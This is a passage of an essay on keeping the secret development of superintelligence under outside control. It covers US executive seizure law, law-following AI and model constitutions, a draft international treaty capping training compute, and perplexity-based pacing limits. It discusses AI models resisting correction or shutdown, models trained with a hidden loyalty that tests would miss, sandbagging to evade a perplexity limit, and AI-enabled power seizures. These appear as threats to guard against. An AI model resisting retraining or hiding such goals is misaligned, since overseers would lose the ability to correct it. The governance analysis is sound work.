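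The argument holds even if no one starts out with bad intentions. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who made reckless decisions early on and fear being put on trial if they give up power, so they ask their AI how to avoid a trial. He used to think the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but now expects that even good people would be tempted.

The argument is weakest where it moves from hidden failures to a hidden catastrophe. Having few reviewers makes it more likely that they will miss something, but not necessarily probable. Kokotajlo compares AI with SpaceX's rockets, which keep blowing up in tests even though engineers understand the physics well. Nobody has comparable laws for how training shapes an AI system's goals, so there is good reason to expect surprises. His rough probabilities for the outcomes add little, because he lists six outcomes but gives figures for seven,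 and the figures add up to 95%. Still, he needs only the weaker claim that secrecy raises both risks, which is hard to dispute.

The main objection is that publicity would speed up rivals. Kokotajlo answers that they will race about as hard without it, and that a published account of a system's abilities and precautions would mostly repeat what Chinese spies already knew or contain nothing that would help China build faster.

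This answer is weaker for American rivals, as a commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* pointed out. American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. News of a breakthrough could show rivals which line of research works and help them raise money, and access to the model could let them train their own systems on its output. Another commenter replied that industry insiders and investors would probably know roughly what was happening anyway. On this view, it matters most whether a company with a larger lead would spend more on safety. Bostrom's argument for secrecy assumes that it at least could, but nobody has shown that it would. A law that applied to every American company would at least avoid putting the most open one at a disadvantage.

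Kokotajlo favours a compromise in which companies keep the weights secret but disclose what their models can do. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish a *safety case*, an argued explanation of why the system does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for problems, but accepts that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. Outsiders could argue with that group but would need legal power to overrule it.

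### What a President can take without Congress

American law already divides power over private companies between the President and Congress. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On 8 April 1952, a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman believed that a strike would endanger the supply of weapons to American troops fighting in Korea. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Truman told Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

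The companies sued. A district judge ordered an end to the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On 2 June, 55 days after the takeover, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's power to issue such an order must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman this power. Being commander in chief of the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep production going. The government had called the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", but that did not give Truman the power to act without it. Black also made clear that Congress could have authorised a seizure.

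The vote was six to three, but the six did not agree on why. According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer*, only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. Lawyers now most often use Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. Most American lawyers would agree, though the centre is named after Jackson and is not a neutral source.

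Jackson argued that a President's power depends on what Congress has done, and he distinguished three situations.

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The President's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and all those that Congress can delegate to him.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President can rely only on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. If Congress stays passive, it may in practice invite him to act.
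- **The action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied.** The President's power is at its lowest. Courts can uphold the action only if Congress has no right to legislate on the subject at all.

Jackson thought Truman's seizure conflicted with the will of Congress because Congress had provided three other ways to deal with such a crisis and Truman had used none of them. The results for an AI company would probably be as follows.

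| What the President does | Position of Congress | Likely outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the company under a new statute | Has authorised it | President wins; owners get compensation |
| Demands priority access to a model already on sale | Has authorised it in the Defense Production Act | President wins |
| Orders the company to retrain a model without its safeguards | Unclear | Either could win |
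| Puts officials in charge of a data centre, with no statute on the subject | Silent | Depends on the emergency and on what Congress does next |
| Takes over the company after Congress has refused him that power | Opposed | Company wins |

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains why forced retraining is hard to classify. The Act doesn't clearly let the President demand something a company doesn't make, and a retrained Claude looks like a new product. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. The company could also argue that training a model is a form of expression, and that the First Amendment might therefore protect it from an order to change the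 model's values.

The legal uncertainty can help the President. Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order. The company might also give in to a threat that would have failed in court. He concludes that Congress should set the rules for military AI, because otherwise the dispute depends on the interpretation of a statute designed for steel mills and tank factories.

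Broad old statutes also weaken the division of power, because a President can claim that Congress already approved something it never considered. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* mentions its use to support a Californian energy supplier in 2001 and to stockpile medical equipment in 2020. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that the Trump administration turned to it in October 2026 to increase fuel production. But much of the original Act has lapsed, and what remains does not mention acquiring shares in companies, as Senator Reed noted at a hearing that Lawfare describes, so a President who wanted to own an AI company would need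 some other authority.

*Youngstown* mainly protects a company that challenges a seizure in court. The steel companies knew about the seizure and immediately sued. If a company's chief executive secretly agreed to share a superintelligence with the President, there would be no seizure to challenge, and those who knew about the deal would have no reason to sue. The President could also argue that Congress had left him free to act, since it could hardly have objected to a particular project it had never heard of.

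Congress could close this gap in advance with a statute that made such an arrangement illegal unless named bodies had approved it. The statute would make clear to every official and engineer involved in a secret agreement that they were breaking the law, though it would not reveal the agreement itself. Those who were reluctant would have a reason to refuse, and a court would be more likely to listen to them.

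### Why the Constitution mostly does not bind the company

Under the *state action doctrine*, most constitutional rights restrain only governments. The FBI would violate the First and Fourth Amendments if it used a superintelligence to read the private messages of every journalist who criticised it, but neither amendment would apply to a company that did the same for its own purposes. The journalists would have to rely on ordinary hacking and privacy laws, which Congress can change or may never have updated. The Constitution also doesn't entitle people to a hearing before a company cuts off a service, even one they depend on.

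An exception applies to a company that takes the place of a government. The Supreme Court case *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) concerned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile owned entirely by the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. It had streets, sewers, shops and a post office, and the company paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. A Jehovah's Witness handed out religious literature on a pavement near the post office. The company forbade this without written permission, and when she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her. Alabama convicted her of trespass.

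The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Apart from its owner, Chickasaw was like any other American town, and its residents needed free speech as much as people elsewhere. The Court reasoned that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the rights of the people who use it limit his own. The problem extended beyond this shipyard suburb. In the early 1920s, about half of soft-coal miners lived in company-owned houses, and in West Virginia almost 80% did.

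The exception is narrow. Alabama had used its criminal law to enforce the company's rule, whereas a company acting on its own would not involve the state. In later cases the Court refused to treat a privately owned shopping centre as a town. A company with a secret superintelligence would resemble Chickasaw even less, because it would have opened nothing to the public. People who depended on a company's AI for most of their public life might someday be able to rely on *Marsh*, but not against a system they had never used.

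Congress would therefore have to impose by statute the checks that the Constitution does not. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the companies can build and outside evaluators have some ability to check, but neither evaluators nor the public have the authority to stop a project, and no structure connects these powers. They compare a better arrangement to a rocket launch, where the controller asks each station in turn whether to proceed and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

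Suppose a company's tests show a new model can do the work of its whole research staff. A statute could forbid the company to train a more capable successor until an independent regulator had approved the plan and a bipartisan committee had seen the evidence. The regulator could stop the work on its own but not take over the system or direct its use. The President would need separate authority from Congress to use it for the military or the police. A court whose judges had security clearance would hear appeals within days. The same rules would apply whether or not the company planned to release the model.

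Under this arrangement, one body can stop the work but several must agree before it continues, which reflects a judgement that wrongly delaying a system does less harm than wrongly approving one. That is reasonable for the first superintelligence, because a mistake may be impossible to reverse, but it would be a poor rule for ordinary software. It is difficult to choose a capability test that catches the dangerous project without giving every regulator a veto over routine work, and AI companies know the most about where that line should be.

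### Limits inside the system itself

Because a superintelligence could replace the people who might refuse an illegal order, some proposals would train the AI system itself to refuse.

*Law-following AI* is AI that will not break the law even when its owner orders it to. It would refuse, for example, to break into a rival's network or help the police search homes without a warrant. A *model constitution* is broader. It is a document that a company writes to shape its AI system's values and conduct, and it has none of the force of a political constitution. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published draft rules that forbid its models to resist correction or shutdown, extend their own remit without authorisation,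 adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors.

These rules could be useful even if they worked imperfectly. Someone plotting a takeover with thousands of AI agents would have to worry that some might refuse, just as plotters today have to worry about human accomplices. The rules would also protect against theft or misuse by a junior employee, who could give the system orders but not retrain it.

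However, an AI system that obeyed the law could still take part in some abuses, because the law does not forbid them all. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies, so the system might help its owner spy on critics wherever no statute forbade it. The law can also be unclear when the system has to act. Two federal courts took months to reach opposite results on whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an AI system that received an order in February could not have known which result would prevail. A system could refuse only obviously illegal orders and refer the rest to a judge, but the people running a secret project might not let it contact one.

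Asking the system to judge legitimacy would cover some of the gaps, but would give it much more discretion. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo writes that the developers would have to decide whether the system should always obey its official instructions, or defy them and alert the public if its makers seem corrupt. They would also have to decide whether it should side with the government or the company's leaders if the two disagree. In a secret project, the executives and officials whose power depends on these decisions would make them. Under constitutional control, the legislature would settle at least the basic rules in public.

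Refusing one's maker also conflicts with accepting correction from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's rules forbid its models to resist being shut down. That is sensible, because a system with bad values would be very hard to fix if it resisted. But if Claude refuses to help Anthropic seize power and then accepts retraining, Anthropic can retrain it until it agrees. The refusal would delay the plan and might alert honest employees, but it would stop the plan only if the people behind it did not control the training.

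Training the system to resist such changes would be a dangerous solution, because nobody, including an elected government, could then correct a mistake in its values. It would be better to let humans change the system only if several people from different institutions agree.

### Who could check the rules or change them in secret

A company that publishes a model constitution may not have trained its hidden models on it. Companies also keep *helpful-only* models, which carry out requests without the usual refusals, for testing and research. This work is legitimate, but it means a version without the public rules may already exist inside the company. Users can't test whether a hidden model behaves as the constitution says, as they can with a released model, because only a few executives and researchers have access to it.

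A developer could also change the rules at the last moment. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* hoped that an idealistic developer, working under the White House, would ignore his orders near the end and adjust the system to serve humanity first, and thought that by then it could be mostly too late to change it back. A less idealistic developer could use the same opportunity to make the system serve himself, perhaps by training it to have a loyalty that ordinary tests would not reveal.

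Requiring outside approval for changes to the most capable models would make it harder for a second developer to do this alone. An embedded evaluator could keep a *cryptographic hash* of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, and use it to check regularly that the company was running the approved version. This would catch a substitution on machines the evaluator could inspect, but not a copy on machines the company had hidden. It also would not show whether the approved version was trustworthy. To judge that, evaluators would need to see the training data and instructions, and they would still face Kokotajlo's problem that nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its weights.

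A political constitution is deliberately hard to change. Amending the American one takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, while a company can rewrite its AI model's constitution whenever it likes. Some rules for AI will turn out to be mistaken, so Congress need not make them as hard to change. It could require public notice and outside approval for changes to the few rules that limit the company's power, and let the company revise the rest freely.

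In the same discussion of Kokotajlo's post, one commenter raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals holds the real power, so informing the President would only transfer that power to the President, and informing the public would lead the government to take control. He also saw no reliable way to combine the wishes of millions of people into a set of goals. If he is right that the goals are fixed permanently, courts and elections will matter very little afterwards.

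That is a good reason to divide control before training finishes, because afterwards may be too late, but it is a weaker reason to give up on dividing it. Legislatures don't combine everyone's wishes perfectly either, but they can rule out goals that serve one person. The same commenter also argued that in a group of idealists and selfish people, each selfish member has to pretend to care about humanity so that the idealists don't unite against him, and the system may end up with the goals he pretends to have. People from different parties and institutions, each afraid that another will get control of the system, have a similar incentive to settle for goals that favour none of them.

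### Whether legislatures are too slow

Truman's lawyers argued that the steel crisis could not wait for the procedures Congress had provided, and a government facing an intelligence explosion would have a stronger case for saying the same. Jackson answered that Congress can grant emergency powers in advance, for the President to use when he needs them. This lets the President act quickly while the public can still read what he is allowed to do. In 1939 the attorney general listed 99 such powers already in law.

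Jackson also compared how Germany, France and Britain had handled emergency powers. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement, and governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler obtained a suspension that was never lifted. In France only parliament could declare a state of siege, and in Britain Parliament could dismiss the ministers who used wartime powers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

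Congress could apply this to AI by letting the President immediately halt a dangerous project or secure its weights. The power would end after perhaps 30 days unless Congress renewed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to invent a rule during a panic. A limit on training could work the same way.

All of this requires Congress to act before the crisis, and its recent record is not encouraging. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. It lapsed during the shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. In September 2026, after attacks on water systems in several states, Congress passed an extension only into early December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing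 law through December* (2026). A long-term renewal had support from both parties, but Rand Paul, a Senate committee chairman, held it up over free speech concerns.

Congress could reduce the damage from its own delays by choosing what happens when it does nothing. If a ban on certain training expires while Congress is deadlocked, the company can go ahead with it, whereas a company whose permission expires has to stop. Expiring permission gives companies a strong interest in helping Congress reach agreement, but it also gives a single obstructive senator much more power over them.

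Even a timely statute may not divide power in practice if one party controls every branch. Jackson recognised that a President leads a party as well as a government, and that party loyalty can extend his control into the branches that are supposed to restrain him. He did not think judges could compensate for this, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers." Giving the minority party its own right to see the evidence would help, because it would not have to rely on the President's allies to ask questions, but it would still lack the votes to stop him.

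### Whether dividing control weakens security

Dividing control increases the number of people who could leak information, and Kokotajlo expects the White House to keep outside experts away from a secret project for this reason. But legislators could approve or reject a project without seeing the weights or the code. They would need to know only what the system could do, how the company had tested it and who was using it.

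Dividing control of the weights themselves should make theft harder. If two people from different institutions have to approve every transfer, a spy who recruits one of them cannot take the model, and neither can a chief executive acting alone. Companies could do this without slowing their research much, because engineers don't need to be able to copy a model out of the data centre to run experiments on it.

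The more serious drawback is delay during an attack. Suppose foreign hackers are using their own AI to shut down power stations, and the company's system could stop them, but the regulator has suspended it over doubts about its reliability. The President would want to switch it on immediately. A short-term emergency power would let him do so, while requiring him to tell Congress and barring him from retraining the system or using it for anything else. Because he might still exaggerate the danger, the power should end unless Congress renews it.

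Delay also matters if a foreign project is close behind. An American statute can make every company in the United States wait for approval, so none loses its place to a domestic rival, but it cannot make a company in China wait. If a review took six months and the American lead was three months, Congress would have to choose between careful oversight and staying ahead, unless China agreed to similar limits.

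## The case for international limits on every developer

Supporters of international limits want them to apply to developers in every country, including China and the United States. They think no company or single state should build superintelligence on its own authority, because people everywhere would bear the risk. If an American system escaped control, Brazilians would suffer as much as Americans, even if Congress had carefully divided power over it.

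In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and citizens signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned a similar demand into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks building superintelligence with anything like present methods would likely cause human extinction.

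Supporters of a ban argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These numbers are guesses about something that has never happened. Someone who put the risk at one in ten thousand would care more about the medicines that a ban might delay. But a ban could also appeal to people who expect a superintelligence to obey its owner, since it might let that owner dominate everyone else.

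### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what the model will be able to do.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without a report |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval in advance and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

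These limits are strict. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). That is 20 times the upper limit. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they couldn't train another GPT-4. The separate limit on further training would stop them from greatly improving an old model. Officials could make exceptions for uses they considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

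For a training run between the two main limits, the developer would have to let inspectors examine all its code and data, and could use only approved methods. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing before the run started.

A limit on computing alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could achieve with 10^22 operations what now takes 10^24, and would not have to report the run. Single discoveries can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold.

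The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would maintain the halt, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving problems of *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and governments had dealt with dangers such as the concentration of power.

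### How inspectors would find a hidden project

Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, and the treaty would track them. Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared buildings open to inspectors. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

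Scher and colleagues' full draft explains that they chose 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Twelve such clusters working together could in principle perform 10^24 operations in two months, so the draft counts chips working together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are.

A company could hardly hide a data centre with 100,000 chips, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find these, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres, and ordinary police work. The treaty would protect and reward whistleblowers and give them confidential ways to report. Governments could also inspect sites where they suspected a violation, using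 *challenge inspections* like those the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. The United States and China would continue to spy on each other.

Under the draft, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. A chief executive who said a secret run was only for a better customer-service model would still have broken the rules.

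The research ban would be harder to enforce, because monitoring data centres would not reveal new ideas. Scher and colleagues would enforce it mainly through the researchers themselves. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them and watch for leaks. This plan made sense when people did the research, but it gets weaker as companies hand the work to AI agents, because fewer employees know enough to report a violation.

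If a country or company broke the rules, the other governments would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues expect that governments might have to disable a persistent violator's chips. This could mean sabotage or an attack on a data centre, and one reason for gathering chips in known places is to make it easier. A government would need to be very sure of its evidence before attacking a nuclear power, and a violator might count on that government hesitating.

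### Milder proposals

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also proposed international inspections in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, with power over any project above a certain level of capability or computing. The new agency could demand audits and restrict how developers used their systems. They suggested that governments might also merge the leading projects into one, or that developers might agree to a yearly limit on progress. They rejected a complete halt because it would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is close to such a halt.

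Altman's position in late 2026 relies more on the companies. He wants the industry to agree on common limits and links this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that the accord emphasises self-regulation and that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

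Belfield proposes an inspection agency that would certify countries' AI rules. Only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. This might be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear technology, because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. He would also have the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies, starting with a pilot project and gradually absorbing other projects. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or country. A real advantage is that several governments might have to agree before anyone could misuse the system. But he leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage, and by then China might have spent years racing against the alliance.

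Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed starting with evaluators embedded in the companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally seeking global cooperation, according to a summary by the news agency ANI. Anthropic has committed only to the evaluators, and its prospectus states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mills quotes a more urgent statement from the company's head of alignment, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

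### A common measure for hidden models

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the industry's most concrete proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and to cross it only after reaching a particular safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The limit would depend partly on perplexity.

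*Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model's predictions are for the next piece of text in material it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and developers usually report its logarithm, which they call *loss*.

Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a later model began producing what he called groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also warned that AI could cause a rush of advances in training "as soon as 2027".

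A shared measure could make some hidden progress visible, because a company can publish a model's score without releasing the model or explaining how it works. OpenAI's graph includes an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2. Microsoft then tested MAI-2 on the same code and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If every developer published such scores, a regulator could see who was ahead without access to anyone's weights. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), but he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

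Comparing companies is harder than the Microsoft example suggests. OpenAI let Microsoft use its test, and Microsoft's model divides text into pieces the same way OpenAI's does. Other companies divide text differently and train on different data, which changes the score.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although they came out almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and by reasoning step by step before answering. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making years of progress by other means.

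A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit by making its model appear weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways to slow progress, and could be one part of a good system.

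Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be, when it should start, or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The lack of a verifier is the biggest problem when development is secret. Companies could compare their hidden models, but a dishonest one could leave its best model off the graph.

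| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | All countries, if possible | Size of training runs; some research | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body |
| OpenAI in 2023 | Any project above a threshold | Safety, use and perhaps yearly progress | International agency |
| Belfield | Countries that want advanced chips | Safety of frontier training | National regulators and an international agency |
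| Amodei | Companies first, then countries | Pace of progress | Embedded evaluators at first |
| Pachocki | Developers that agree | Capability, until a safety milestone | Not specified |

### Whether limits would drive the work underground

A company barred from training a larger model has a new reason to train one secretly. The usual reply is that companies already keep their best models internal, and that under the draft treaty they would at least have to hide the chips too. This is convincing if a company acts alone, because its own government would be looking for it, but less so if the government is helping. Scher and colleagues admit that registering chips may not be enough if a country undermines its own register. In 2025 they thought that large secret state facilities probably did not yet exist, but that governments might start building them once they understood what superintelligence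 could do.

A company might also do forbidden research in a declared data centre. At first, the treaty's inspectors would check mainly whether chips were running an existing model, which is allowed, or training a new one. Using thousands of AI agents to look for better training methods would count as running an existing model. The inspectors might see nothing wrong until the company tested the new methods, and small tests would need no approval.

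Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before any AI could do much of the work of AI research, because afterwards governments would have to control how companies used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so the limits on training in their draft treaty may be too narrow for the most advanced companies. A treaty negotiated now would probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft includes.

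### Whether a treaty would only move the power

Under the draft, an executive council would supervise the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries outside the treaty could not get AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. India or Brazil might reasonably ask why two countries that had led AI development should decide which AI systems everyone else could train.

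Scher and colleagues answer that the treaty reflects the power these countries already have, and that other members could join the council later. They also think the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, whereas under their plan nobody would have it. This answer works better for a ban than for a joint project like Belfield's, because a group that captured a joint project would have superintelligence. A government that abused its power under a ban could stop others from building useful AI, which would be unfair and harmful, but it would not gain superintelligence by doing so.

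But the ban might not last forever. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is a development project under global monitoring, which would again raise the question of who controls the system. The two governments on the council could also agree to raise the limits sooner. They would have more time to design safeguards than during a race, but the draft doesn't say how the rest of the world could make them use that time to do so.

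The inspections also carry risks. Governments would monitor researchers, and could use the same powers against critics. Chinese inspectors would have physical access to American data centres containing valuable models, and American inspectors to Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leak secrets. They hope tamper-resistant features built into chips will eventually reduce the need for visits, but think the features are probably two to five years away.

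### Whether the United States and China would agree

Neither the United States nor China can solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign the treaty they proposed.

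Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that countries usually create major international institutions only after a crisis. The United Nations followed the Second World War, and the nuclear inspection agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When countries discussed AI at a United Nations summit in 2024, they had no interest in creating an ambitious institution and no money for one. Waiting for a crisis is risky because the first disaster involving superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond. Chesterman mentions one encouraging exception, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments agreed on quickly. He also saw signs that, by the middle of 2026, fears about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Mythos were changing attitudes.

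Companies complicate the negotiations too, because a president can't offer to limit a model he doesn't know exists. Chesterman points out that governments control markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, but a few companies decide what to build and how fast.

The American and Chinese governments have at least started to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November.

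These arrangements resemble the first stage of the gradual plan that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build confidence and share information before they accept binding limits. They don't commit either country to limit training or admit inspectors. Arms control has often developed in stages like these over years or decades, but negotiators may have only months if AI research accelerates in 2027 as Pachocki fears.

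## Could a company keep it hidden?

Congress and inspectors cannot act on a system they don't know about, so every plan for outside control depends on someone finding out in time. An outsider might notice the buildings, the chip orders or the spending, learn of the system from an employee or a spy, or come across something it had done.

### Buildings, electricity and chips

A company would find it very hard to hide how much computing power it has. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to the research group Epoch AI. Much smaller sites also attract attention. In spring 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres larger than 20 megawatts, though it still needed the governor's signature, and nearly a dozen other states were considering pauses or bans, according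 to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* A 20-megawatt site holds about 13,000 chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size, though complaints from neighbours might well draw attention to it first.

The work done inside a data centre is much easier to hide. A building that runs a chatbot for millions of customers looks the same from the road or from a satellite as one that runs thousands of research agents. The electricity supplier might be able to tell slightly more, because customers use the chatbot less at night, while research agents can run all night. But companies have good reason to fill the quiet hours with research anyway, so a steady load proves very little.

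Chip and cloud contracts reveal a company's scale earlier than its buildings do, and to people with more reason to pay attention. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts Google's share at about $114.5 billion, Amazon's at $110 billion or more and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion, spread over seven to ten years. All three compete with Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out, so these rivals know roughly how much computing it will have years in advance.

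Outsiders know much less about what Anthropic will do with its computing capacity than about how much it has. AI companies have to book capacity long before they know how much their customers will need, so even a large surplus has an innocent explanation. In principle, an outsider could estimate how much computing the customers use and subtract it from the total to find how much is unaccounted for. That would require reliable figures for how many requests the company serves and how much computing each one takes.

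Spending figures are too coarse to help much in detecting a secret project. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which covers both training models and running them for customers. A secret project that took a tenth of that would have cost about $900 million. But the total was nearly four times as high as a year earlier, growing by about 12% a month, so the project would have been smaller than one month's ordinary growth.

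### Investors

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose information it would otherwise keep private. Anthropic revealed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. On Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus also describes self-improving AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A shareholder could learn from this what the company planned to build, but not how capable its internal models already were.

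The disclosure also came late. Anthropic had confidentially filed an early version with the regulator in June, about four months before the public saw anything. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and has not had to publish a comparable document.

A company with enough cash could avoid investors' questions. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, more than the $10 billion to $100 billion suggested earlier as the cost of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than $131 billion, so little of this money is spare, but the computing it has promised to buy is what a secret project would need. Large private investors might know more than the public does, but they too would lose money if the news led the government to step in.

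### Foreign spies

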